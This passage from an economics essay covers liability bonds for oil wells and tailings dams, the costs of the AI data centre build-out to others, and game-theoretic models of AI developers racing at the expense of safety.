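| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
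| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Insurers charged more to companies with bad records or few assets, and those with the worst records tended to leave. Output fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of companies. Most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so total oil output in Texas did not fall much.

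The environmental effects were large. The number of unplugged wells left to the state by companies going out of business fell from about 16 a month to about 3, a drop of 65% when measured per lease. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%, mostly because small companies committed fewer of them. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

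The blowout figure is less certain than the others because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to companies, so he compared all of Texas before and after the law. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, he estimated a 51% drop. He also checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed around that time and found them mostly procedural.

This evidence is much stronger than that from the studies of tailings dams, because the rule changed on a known date and affected some companies before others. It shows that companies behave differently when they face more of the cost of harm that appears later. Some of the lost production had probably cost society more than it was worth.

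The law only partly solved the problem. A Texas company with 100 or more wells could still meet the requirement with $250,000, or at most $2,500 a well, while plugging one cost $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas had more than 150,000 inactive wells that year and nearly 8,900 with no solvent owner. From September 2027 the state must enforce new rules requiring owners to plug wells they have no further use for.

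Larger companies can also sell old wells before they have to pay to plug them. The NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than idle wells that had not been sold, and the gap was largest for wells sold to small firms. But small firms can run some old wells more cheaply, and the wells they bought were more likely to keep producing, so a ban on sales would also stop some useful ones.

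Mining companies have been selling weak mines to smaller owners since the boom ended. Bowker and Chambers warn that regulators hesitate to demand repairs from these owners because the cost could bankrupt them and leave the public responsible for the dam.

### The 2020 standard

Bonds work well for predictable costs, such as closing a mine or plugging a well. They work less well for dam disasters, which may never happen but could cost more than the company is worth. Liability for AI disasters is limited in the same way, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay. Roche and colleagues propose a global insurance pool for mines. They also call for rules on construction and independent inspection, which can prevent a failure whether or not the owner could pay for the damage.

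After Brumadinho, the UN Environment Programme, a mining industry association and a network of investors developed the voluntary Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, published in August 2020. According to Womp's *Tailings Management*, companies that adopted the standard rewrote their rules and gave larger roles to independent reviewers and to the "engineer of record", who is responsible for a dam's design and condition. Few companies outside Brazil have switched to safer storage methods such as filtering out the water and stacking the tailings.

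The Brazilian state of Minas Gerais went further by banning upstream dams and ordering companies to dismantle or convert more than 40 existing ones within two years. The rule applies to every company in the state, so one that complies doesn't lose out to a local rival that keeps the cheaper method. Old dams elsewhere will be harder to fix. SRK Consulting's *Accelerating the pathway to safer more sustainable tailings management* warns that many dams owned by major companies do not meet the standard's minimum requirements and may never be able to.

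In February 2025, a tailings dam collapsed at a Chinese-owned copper mine in Zambia and released acidic waste into a stream that feeds the Kafue River, a major source of drinking water. World Mine Tailings Failures has forecast 13 catastrophic failures from 2025 to 2029, or 2.6 a year, compared with 1.5 a year in the 2010s.

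## The AI data centre build-out and its costs to others

Data centres, which house the computers behind AI and other online services, affect other people as soon as they connect to the grid, whereas mine tailings can do harm long after the metal is sold. The companies building data centres may also be overbuilding at their own expense, because each hopes to be among the few that come to dominate AI.

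### How much companies are spending

Five American companies do most of the building. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the companies' capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and machines).

| $ billion | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
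| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Total compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Spending in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The comparison with the AI build-out is approximate because the companies' figures are worldwide and include other spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses. They also leave out smaller builders, five of which spent about $38 billion in 2025.

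The forecasts have since risen. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the four largest companies expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, even without Oracle. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier, and they seem likely to spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

Some of this money pays for higher prices rather than more equipment. According to TechNode Global, Chia Der Jiun, the head of Singapore's central bank, said the race had led to competition for scarce chips and energy and a rising unit cost of computing power. When chip makers have no more to sell, companies that outbid each other are mostly transferring money to the chip makers rather than wasting it.

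### Debt and circular deals

The companies used to pay for data centres out of their own earnings, but those earnings no longer cover the cost. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026.

Borrowing has filled much of the gap. AI firms sold $243 billion of bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, as Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues report in *AI and the global economy* (2026). They also owed $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, still judged the risks to financial stability moderate.

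Companies have also made commitments that do not yet count as capital spending. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Meta owns a one-fifth stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start renting the buildings in 2028 and 2029.

Another source of money is circular financing. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) describes how a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which promises to buy chips or computing power from it for several years. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 in a developer, and the developer spends the $10 on chips that cost $4 to make. The chip maker reports $10 of revenue, but it has in effect traded $4 worth of production costs for a stake in the developer. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

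### The BIS model of the race

*The AI investment race*, by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models this competition as a contest for a few dominant positions, much like the prize contests described earlier. In the model, committing early gives a company a head start, and the company can use debt and circular deals to commit before it has earned the money.

Those deals also make a bust more likely and more damaging. AI hardware has few other uses, so if revenue disappoints and several indebted companies have to sell at once, the obvious buyers are AI companies with the same problem. Suppose a company borrowed 60 to buy chips for 100. If it has to sell them for 40, its shareholders lose everything and its lenders lose 20. One company's failure can also spread to others because they hold stakes in each other.

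Rungcharoenkitkul used company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's parameters. Under fairly conservative assumptions, investment comes to about 1.5 times the efficient level. It rises to around three times the efficient level if buyers respond less to lower prices.

Demand determines how much of a newcomer's revenue comes at the expense of existing sellers. Suppose the industry sells 100 units of computing power at a price of 1 each, and a newcomer adds 10 units. If the price has to fall by 5% to sell all 110, the newcomer earns 9.5 but existing sellers lose 5, so the industry's revenue grows by only 4.5. If the price has to fall by 8%, the newcomer earns 9.2, but the industry's revenue grows by only 1.2. In both cases the newcomer would profit from spending 9 on its 10 units.

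Buyers gain from the lower price, however. The model's efficient level depends on the technology's social returns, but the version in the *Annual Economic Report* calculates the industry's net surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt payments. This leaves out what AI is worth to buyers beyond the price they pay, a benefit that Zhang and colleagues estimated to be larger than the business stealing. If the figure of 1.5 is based on the same calculation, it probably overstates the excess.

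That sum also excludes pollution and the risk of an AI disaster, and counting them would lower the efficient level. So the figure of 1.5 describes how competition distorts investment, not environmental or safety harm.

The four largest companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If the ratio applied to that spending, about $240 billion of it would be excess at 1.5 times the efficient level, and about $490 billion at three times.

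### What would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter start from the opposite assumption, that companies are investing sensibly, and work out what would have to be true for the investment to pay. In their model, leaving aside the chance of further booms, the AI industry adds capital until

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

where z is the industry's productivity, K is its capital, α is the share of output that goes to capital, r is the return investors require and δ is the rate at which equipment loses value. The left side is what the last unit of capital produces in a year, and the right side is what it costs. If r and δ stay the same, z/K has to stay the same too, so doubling productivity makes it worthwhile to own twice as much capital.

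By this reasoning, the investment expected through 2027 makes sense if the AI industry's productivity has jumped to about 2.7 times its earlier level. That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also consider a case with a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, where the extra growth reaches as much as 58 points. Other estimates are much lower. Aldasoro and colleagues put the median at around 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or about 2 points over four years.

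Companies would need to expect productivity to rise to 2.7 times its earlier level to justify their investment, but they could be wrong. The model also treats the AI industry as a single investor with no rivals to take revenue from. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that a third of the capital existed only because of the race. Productivity would then have to rise to only 1.8 times its earlier level to justify the rest.

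### Unmet demand and falling share prices

A better argument for the spending is that customers are waiting for more capacity. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026, as Chittum reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). Revenue at Microsoft's Azure cloud business grew by 48% and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, which suggests that little of the industry's equipment is idle.

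But some of that demand depends on investors' money. Circular deals pay for part of it, and some AI services still cost more to run than they earn. Meta expects its AI agent, Muse, to become profitable only after large cuts in running costs, including a more than tenfold improvement over the next year. Developers racing each other will also want more computing power than they otherwise would, just as the fishing derbies probably created extra work for shipyards.

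Investors became less confident that autumn. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, their worst day ever, erasing about $500 billion of the company's market value. Amazon's fell by roughly 7% the same evening, although Microsoft's had risen by about 4% the day before. Alphabet and Amazon had both missed analysts' forecasts. Alphabet's search business had also grown more slowly than expected, and investors worried that AI was replacing it.

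These falls suggest that investors expected less profit from the two companies than before. They don't show that there are too many data centres. Profits can be lower than expected because competition passes the benefits on to customers, and the investment may then still be good for society.

### What a bust would leave behind

If the AI boom ended badly, it would probably leave less behind than the telecoms boom did. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) point out in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* that AI chips, unlike telecoms equipment, don't last long enough for spare ones to help new competitors much. An earlier version of their argument, Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts a chip's useful life at one to three years, although companies spread its cost over five or six.

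Alphabet, for example, spent about $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter of 2026. It assumes the equipment will last six years, which spreads the cost to $5.5 billion a year. If the equipment lasted only three years, the annual cost would be $11 billion, and Alphabet's reported profits would be lower.

The chips may not have a short life, because older ones can still do less demanding work. The buildings last much longer, and they accounted for about a third of Alphabet's spending on computing infrastructure that quarter. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that a data centre can remain useful after a bust, though it may be in the wrong place or tied to an expensive power contract. He also points out that profitable companies are doing much of the investing, unlike the indebted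 newcomers of the telecoms boom.

### Household electricity bills

The world's data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of global consumption, according to International Energy Agency figures in Gui and Dai's *Power Couple?* (2026). That is a little more than twice what Bitcoin mining uses. The total includes ordinary online services such as video streaming, so AI accounts for only part of it. The agency expects the total to more than double by 2030.

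A small share of the world's electricity can be a large share of a region's. In an Ohio area with many data centres, the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a bill increase of $27 in June 2025. Faivre and Cen (2026) identify data centre demand as one of the causes in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Data centres therefore added at most $27 to those bills, and possibly much less.

Virginia's legislature commissioned a more careful study, published in 2024, which Marciniak summarises. It found that data centres were paying the full cost of their service, so other customers were not subsidising them. But it estimated that future growth in demand could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's costs.

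Both findings can be true because utilities usually average the costs of old and new power plants. Suppose existing plants supply 100 units at 5 each, and data centres need another 50 units, which new plants can supply at 8 each. If everyone pays the average, the price rises from 5 to 6. The data centres pay their share of the total cost by the usual accounting, yet households pay 20% more. Household bills would stay the same only if the data centres paid 8 per unit. Their owners could fairly object that utilities don't charge new housing estates the full cost of new supply.

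As with Bitcoin mining, some of the extra money simply goes to power producers. New plants and power lines do use up resources, but they are an external cost only if someone other than the data centre pays for them.

Households could end up paying for unneeded power plants if AI companies overestimate how much electricity they will use. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on capacity for a data centre that uses only 40% of it. If the data centre pays only for what it uses, the utility is left $60 million short each year, and regulators may let it charge other customers the difference. Ohio now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, which would reduce the shortfall to $15 million at most.

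### Waiting for a grid connection

Data centres can also use up the local grid's capacity to connect new customers. In West London, grid operators allocated connections on a first-come, first-served basis. From 2022 they warned some housing developers that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection, according to a London Assembly report that Marciniak cites. Population growth and the switch to electric heating and transport also contributed to the shortage. Electricity bills don't reflect the harm to people who can't move into a home because it has no power.

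Ireland has gone further in making data centres pay for the pressure they put on the grid. Their share of the country's electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and could reach 31% by 2034 under existing contracts. The Irish regulator now requires new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand, as well as additional renewable power. This raises the cost of building there, but a company that still builds pays for much of the capacity it needs.

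### Emissions, air and water

Fossil fuels supply most of the electricity that data centres use. At the emissions rate reported for Bitcoin mining, 415 TWh would produce about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because Bitcoin miners use a relatively clean electricity mix. These emissions harm people around the world, most of whom have no connection to the companies.

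It is harder to say how much new data centres will add to emissions. The International Energy Agency expects renewables to meet about half of the growth in data centres' electricity demand. Some researchers think this demand will speed up investment in clean energy. Others point to utilities that have postponed closing coal and gas plants, reopened old ones or built new gas plants for data centres. A company can buy as much wind power as it uses and still raise total emissions if those wind farms would otherwise have supplied other customers.

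Running old power plants harder also worsens the air for people who live near them. These people may live far from the data centre and get none of the jobs or tax revenue it brings. Because a grid mixes electricity from many plants, one plant's pollution is hard to attribute to a particular customer.

Some data centres also use large amounts of water for cooling. In February 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in Santiago and required the environmental assessment to include the effects of climate change on the city's groundwater. Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling, which saves water but usually uses more electricity.

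Faivre and Cen also mention reports from residents whose water pressure changed after data centres arrived. Such reports justify taking measurements, but on their own they can't show whether the data centre caused the change. The effect would depend heavily on local conditions, since the same amount of water matters much more during a drought.

### Do better chips save electricity?

Better chips need less electricity for each computation, but this has not reduced the total that data centres use. Ireland's data centres more than quadrupled their share of national electricity demand over a decade when chips became much more efficient. That doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, because demand for online services would have grown anyway.

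In Bitcoin mining, savings per guess led miners to make more guesses. The effect may be weaker for AI because chips are such a large part of the cost. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a computation and chips make up the rest. A chip that halves the electricity needed lowers the total cost by only 5%. The number of computations would have to double to cancel the electricity saving, which seems unlikely after such a small price cut. But if the price of the chip halves and its electricity use stays the same, the cost falls by 45%, and every extra computation adds to total electricity use. New chips are often both cheaper and more efficient per computation, so total electricity use could rise or fall.

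More efficient chips probably save very little electricity where the supply of electricity limits construction. A company that has waited years for a 100-megawatt connection will install more chips if new ones are twice as efficient, rather than use only 50 megawatts.

Gui and Dai model when the cost of energy discourages developers from building more capable AI systems, which need more electricity. Suppose that doubling a system's capability takes three times the electricity but makes the system four times as valuable. If the system is worth building, the developer will make it as capable as current technology allows, even if that means using coal or gas. New renewable power can then make more AI possible without replacing fossil fuels. If doubling capability only doubles the value, the extra electricity eventually costs more than the added capability is worth, and the developer may stop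 before reaching the limit of current technology.

Competition can make AI developers more sensitive to electricity costs because it lowers profit margins, so each developer earns less from extra capability. In Gui and Dai's model of two developers, this encourages cleaner development when the market is moderately valuable. If the market is valuable enough, margins stay high despite competition, and both developers may build the most capable systems they can while relying partly on fossil fuels.

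## Why competing AI developers move faster than they would jointly choose

Competition can also make AI developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) set out an early model of this and started a line of similar work. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, which nobody knows beforehand, and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its care. If skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each team thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster, n teams each choose a care level of 1/n. Two teams therefore face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. If the two teams know each other's skill, their chance of disaster rises to 67%, because a leader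 with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. If skill is unknown and two teams mind losing only half as much, they take no risks.

### What a month of delay is worth

That model is about care and leaves out speed, which worries many people in the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI systems, asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026). Their employers could slow down without the government's help, but one that did so alone might lose its lead.

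*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much this threat speeds developers up during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes their systems more powerful. Safety research always gets 5%, so each developer only decides how to split the rest between customers and capability research.

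A disaster at any one developer would end the prospects of them all. The hazard is the monthly rate at which a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. It rises as systems become more capable and when their capability grows quickly. It falls as developers learn about safety, and each month of safety research cuts it by about 8% at every later stage. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard. For example, a rate of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12%, which means an 11% chance of disaster.

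At the speed of the race, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 10.8 percentage points because developers would learn more from safety research, and raise it by 2.6 points because dangerous systems would be in use for longer. Gan calls the net reduction, about 8.3 points, the value of a month, or V. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only add to the hazard and V would be negative.

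Developers also lose something by waiting, because money that arrives later is worth less to them. Let r be the rate at which they discount the future each month. If they all had to follow a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, they would accept another month of delay as long as

V ≥ r

Now suppose that N developers choose separately, and that nobody gains by being first. When one of them delays by a month, the others carry on, so the industry's cumulative hazard falls by only V/N. The delay protects the other developers too, but the one that waits gets nothing for that. It accepts the month only if V/N is at least r, or

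V ≥ Nr

In a race, the developer that waits also becomes less likely to win a commercial prize. Let κ measure how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and let π be the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain (not the number 3.14). A month's delay then costs the developer a further κ(N − 1)π/N of what it expects to earn. It waits only if V/N covers both costs, which means

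V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. Suppose that each of the three developers will be worth 1 if there is no disaster and that the winner gets a further 3. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects to end up with 2. If one developer delays by a month, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. This lowers its expected payoff by 0.05, or 2.5%, and discounting lowers it by another 0.25%. But its delay removes only a third of V, so V has to be three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, for the delay to be worthwhile.

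The 2.5% is business stealing, because rivals gain exactly the chance of winning that the developer gives up. Under a common rule, no developer overtakes another, so this loss disappears.

| | Lowest V at which they accept another month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
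| Separate choices, no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

A developer that spends only 0.06% of its compute on capability research could still be doing a lot of it, because Gan assumes that each developer's compute keeps doubling every six months, however the developer uses it. After 69 months, 0.06% would be about 1.7 times all the compute the developer had at the start.

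The model is therefore about how quickly companies turn computing power into more capable systems, and it doesn't explain why they build so many data centres.

The common rule in the table is the one that suits the developers best, and it may not be best for everyone else. Gan's model leaves out the harm a disaster would do to others, which would be a reason to go even more slowly. It also leaves out the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would be a reason to go faster.

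### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* and uses them to describe a scenario, so they are not findings. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their compute into capability research, then picks the value of κ that would make them do so. The exercise therefore can't show how fast developers are racing, but it does show how much the prize must matter to explain a given speed, and how much more slowly the same developers would go under a common rule.

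The result is quite sensitive to κ. If κ were half as large, racing developers would spend 8% of their compute on capability research, the takeoff period would last 29 months, and the chance of disaster would be 49%. If κ were twice as large, they would spend 95%, the most the model allows, the takeoff period would last 15 months, and the chance of disaster would be 81%.

Gan asks how much of the extra danger comes from competition for the prize and how much from developers ignoring the risks they create for one another. The chance of disaster is 75% in the race, 69 points higher than under the common rule. Removing the prize for speed lowers it to 12%, so the prize seems to explain 63 of those 69 points, or 91%.

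The answer changes if developers first count all of the hazard they create. They then accept another month whenever V is at least 2.75%, and the chance of disaster falls to 33%. Removing the prize after that lowers the chance to 6%, a drop that accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed, including its better chance of winning.

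The split also depends on how dangerous full speed is.

| Prize's share of the gap | 75% chance of disaster at full speed | 25% chance of disaster at full speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Prize removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

So the prize for speed is, on average, the main reason developers race in only the more dangerous scenario. If the chance of disaster at full speed were below about 12%, developers would put more than half of their compute into capability research even without the prize, because delay would prevent so little harm. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of disaster are 5–10%, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) likewise find that two firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low.

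The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed would last less than about 13 months. The same total danger would then fall within fewer months, so moving through them faster would avoid more exposure. With κ unchanged, racing developers would again spend as much on capability research as the model allows.

### More competitors, more danger

When more players compete for a fixed prize, their total spending rises. Developers in Gan's model likewise race harder when there are more of them.

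| Developers | Lowest V at which they accept another month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Each new developer gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces each developer's share of the total hazard, so one developer's restraint achieves less.

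These figures assume that four developers working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than two. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, developers may slow down somewhat as the field grows beyond three. Total risk still rises with each newcomer, at least up to the five developers that Gan considers.

Newcomers in Gan's model bring their own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that risk also rises when a fixed amount is divided among more firms. The firms in its model compete to be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end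 in disaster.

Once the market exceeds a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster that someone else caused.

Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that wins the race, that every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and that the chance of disaster is 60% whoever wins. The winner should expect to lose 20. A firm that drops out while the others continue should expect to lose 60, so it would rather try to win. If every firm would instead lose 1,000 in a disaster, the expected losses rise to 560 and 600, but winning is still better by 40. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that a disaster shared by everyone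 doesn't deter a race, however large the disaster is.

This reasoning works only if a firm can't make a disaster less likely by holding back. In Gan's model, a firm can, so the danger restrains each developer a little. *Racing to Ruin* describes another form of restraint, in which firms facing a high risk would stop if their rivals stopped too.

The result can also explain why some AI executives warn about AI disasters while spending billions on more powerful systems. They may sincerely want rules that slow everyone down but see no point in slowing down alone. A company could also say this insincerely, and the model can't be used to distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones.

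### Does cheaper compute make AI more dangerous?

When guesses get cheaper, a Bitcoin miner can only use the savings to make more of them. AI developers can use cheaper compute for safety research as well as capability research, so a fall in its price is less obviously harmful.

Gan's equations imply that if cheaper chips doubled every developer's compute, and the three racing developers kept the same split between capability and safety research, the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 14 and the chance of disaster would rise from 75% to about 82%. This result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that capability research goes faster with more compute, while safety knowledge depends on time and on the share of compute that safety research gets. Doubling compute without changing that share therefore adds nothing to what developers learn about safety.

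Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow extra compute to improve both. Their developers buy compute at a given price and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning a fixed prize, and safety:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety is measured as odds, so a value of 9 means nine chances of avoiding disaster for every chance of causing one. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β show how strongly each kind of research responds to more compute, and θ shows how much harder it is to make a better system safe. When the developers are alike, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if and only if

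θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so four times as much compute doubles what each kind of research achieves. A developer starts with safety odds of 9 to 1, or a 10% chance of disaster. The price of compute then falls so far that the developer buys four times as much for each purpose. The table shows the effect for three values of θ.

| θ | Effect of more safety research | Effect of doubled performance | New odds of safety | New chance of disaster |
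| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | × 2 | ÷ 1.4 | 12.7 to 1 | 7.3% |
| 1 | × 2 | ÷ 2 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | × 2 | ÷ 2.8 | 6.4 to 1 | 13.6% |

The table keeps the split between performance and safety fixed. Jensen and colleagues let developers change it and found the same dividing line. They solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so the rule is a well-tested pattern rather than a mathematical proof.

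It is hard to say which side of the line real AI falls on. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, and they take this as a sign that cheaper compute might improve safety. That seems optimistic to me, because giving harmless answers in a chat is much easier than staying under human control while doing research that no human can fully check, and θ could be much higher for the harder problem.

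The effect of cheaper compute also depends on who gets it. If only one developer does, a small discount can raise the chance of disaster, but a large enough one lowers it almost to zero. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that the others can't threaten it, so it can spend heavily on safety. This result assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that also earned more from a better system would keep improving performance even without a serious rival.

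Giving the discount to the most cautious developer can raise the risk of a disaster. Its less cautious rivals may cut corners to keep up, and its own extra spending on safety may not make up for that. Under many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried, giving the discount to the developer less worried about a disaster was safer, because the more cautious one would cut fewer corners in response.

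Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical market size, it also makes a disaster more likely. Below that size, it makes a disaster less likely, because firms that expect to benefit from AGI use some of the extra resources to make it safer. A limit on compute could therefore raise the risk of disaster in an industry with only a few developers, even though it would slow them down.

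Cheaper compute is therefore most likely to be dangerous when many closely matched developers get it at once and capability research responds to it more strongly than safety research does. Today's industry looks more like this than like one with a single well-supplied leader. But nobody knows the critical market size or the value of θ, so this is a judgement based on the models, not a measured effect of chip prices.

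### When firms wait for a rival to go first

Competition doesn't always make firms hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. An early release wins a larger share of the later market, but it also reveals whether the system is safe, and a rival with similar technology can learn from that without releasing its own system first.

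Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of being safe, and if it is, the whole market earns the firms 10 in each of two periods. The firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. In the first case, releasing an unsafe system costs 50 in total, tests catch every unsafe system, and a firm that releases alone keeps 80% of the later market. In the second case, an unsafe release costs 60, tests catch 71% of unsafe systems, and a firm that releases alone keeps 60%. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods.

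| The firm | Its rival | Perfect tests, large lead | Weaker tests, small lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases now | Releases now | 3 | 2 |
| Releases now | Waits | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Waits | Releases now | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Waits | Waits | 4 | 1 |

With perfect tests and a large lead, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both release and earn 3 each, although each would earn 4 if both waited. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the example of two firms with cheap capacity.

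With weaker tests and a small lead, each firm does better by waiting, in the hope that its rival will go first and find out whether the technology is safe. Neither goes first, so each earns 1 instead of the 2 it would earn if both released.

Similar technology can encourage firms to wait, but it can also encourage them to race. If one firm's system is safe, its rival's is more likely to be safe too, so the firms are more likely to compete in the later market, where an early lead is valuable. With perfect tests, if the two systems' safety were unrelated, a firm would release early only if it expected its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

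Firms that wait longer than is in their own interest may still benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when a disaster would do a lot of harm to society, it is generally best if neither firm releases early.

But waiting to learn from a rival makes sense only if the firm would survive the rival's mistake. This model assumes that a firm can stop the harm by withdrawing an unsafe system. That may be realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but in Gan's model a single disaster ends everyone's prospects, including those of a firm that waited. The model of waiting also concerns the release of finished systems, and a developer can delay a release while continuing its research internally.

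### Is there a race to win?

All the models that predict a race assume that getting ahead is worth a lot. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026) that it isn't. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of their argument applies to companies too.

The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but some argue that the AI race has no such finish line. They also argue that knowledge leaks quickly, so when the leader speeds up, its rivals do too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The company said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released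 a similar model, R1, four months later.

Rivals can also train their own models on a leader's answers. Anthropic says three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Customers don't seem very loyal either. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which protects the leader, but Arbel and Tokson see little of this effect in AI. The sales figures from OpenRouter support their view, because leading models there soon lost ground to newer ones. Choi and colleagues are less sure that leads are lost so easily. They point out that users' corrections help a developer improve its models, and that an AI assistant is inconvenient to replace once it has learned someone's habits.

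*Against Racing to AGI* raises a related doubt about whether the winner of a race to AGI could really dominate the losers.

If leads are short and worth little, κ or π in Gan's formula should be lower, and developers would have less reason to hurry. Even with the κ that Gan chose to explain a fast race, a four-month lead like OpenAI's would raise a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to only 40%. But small advantages can drive a race, as in the earlier example, where a single month added only 1.6 percentage points to the chance of winning.

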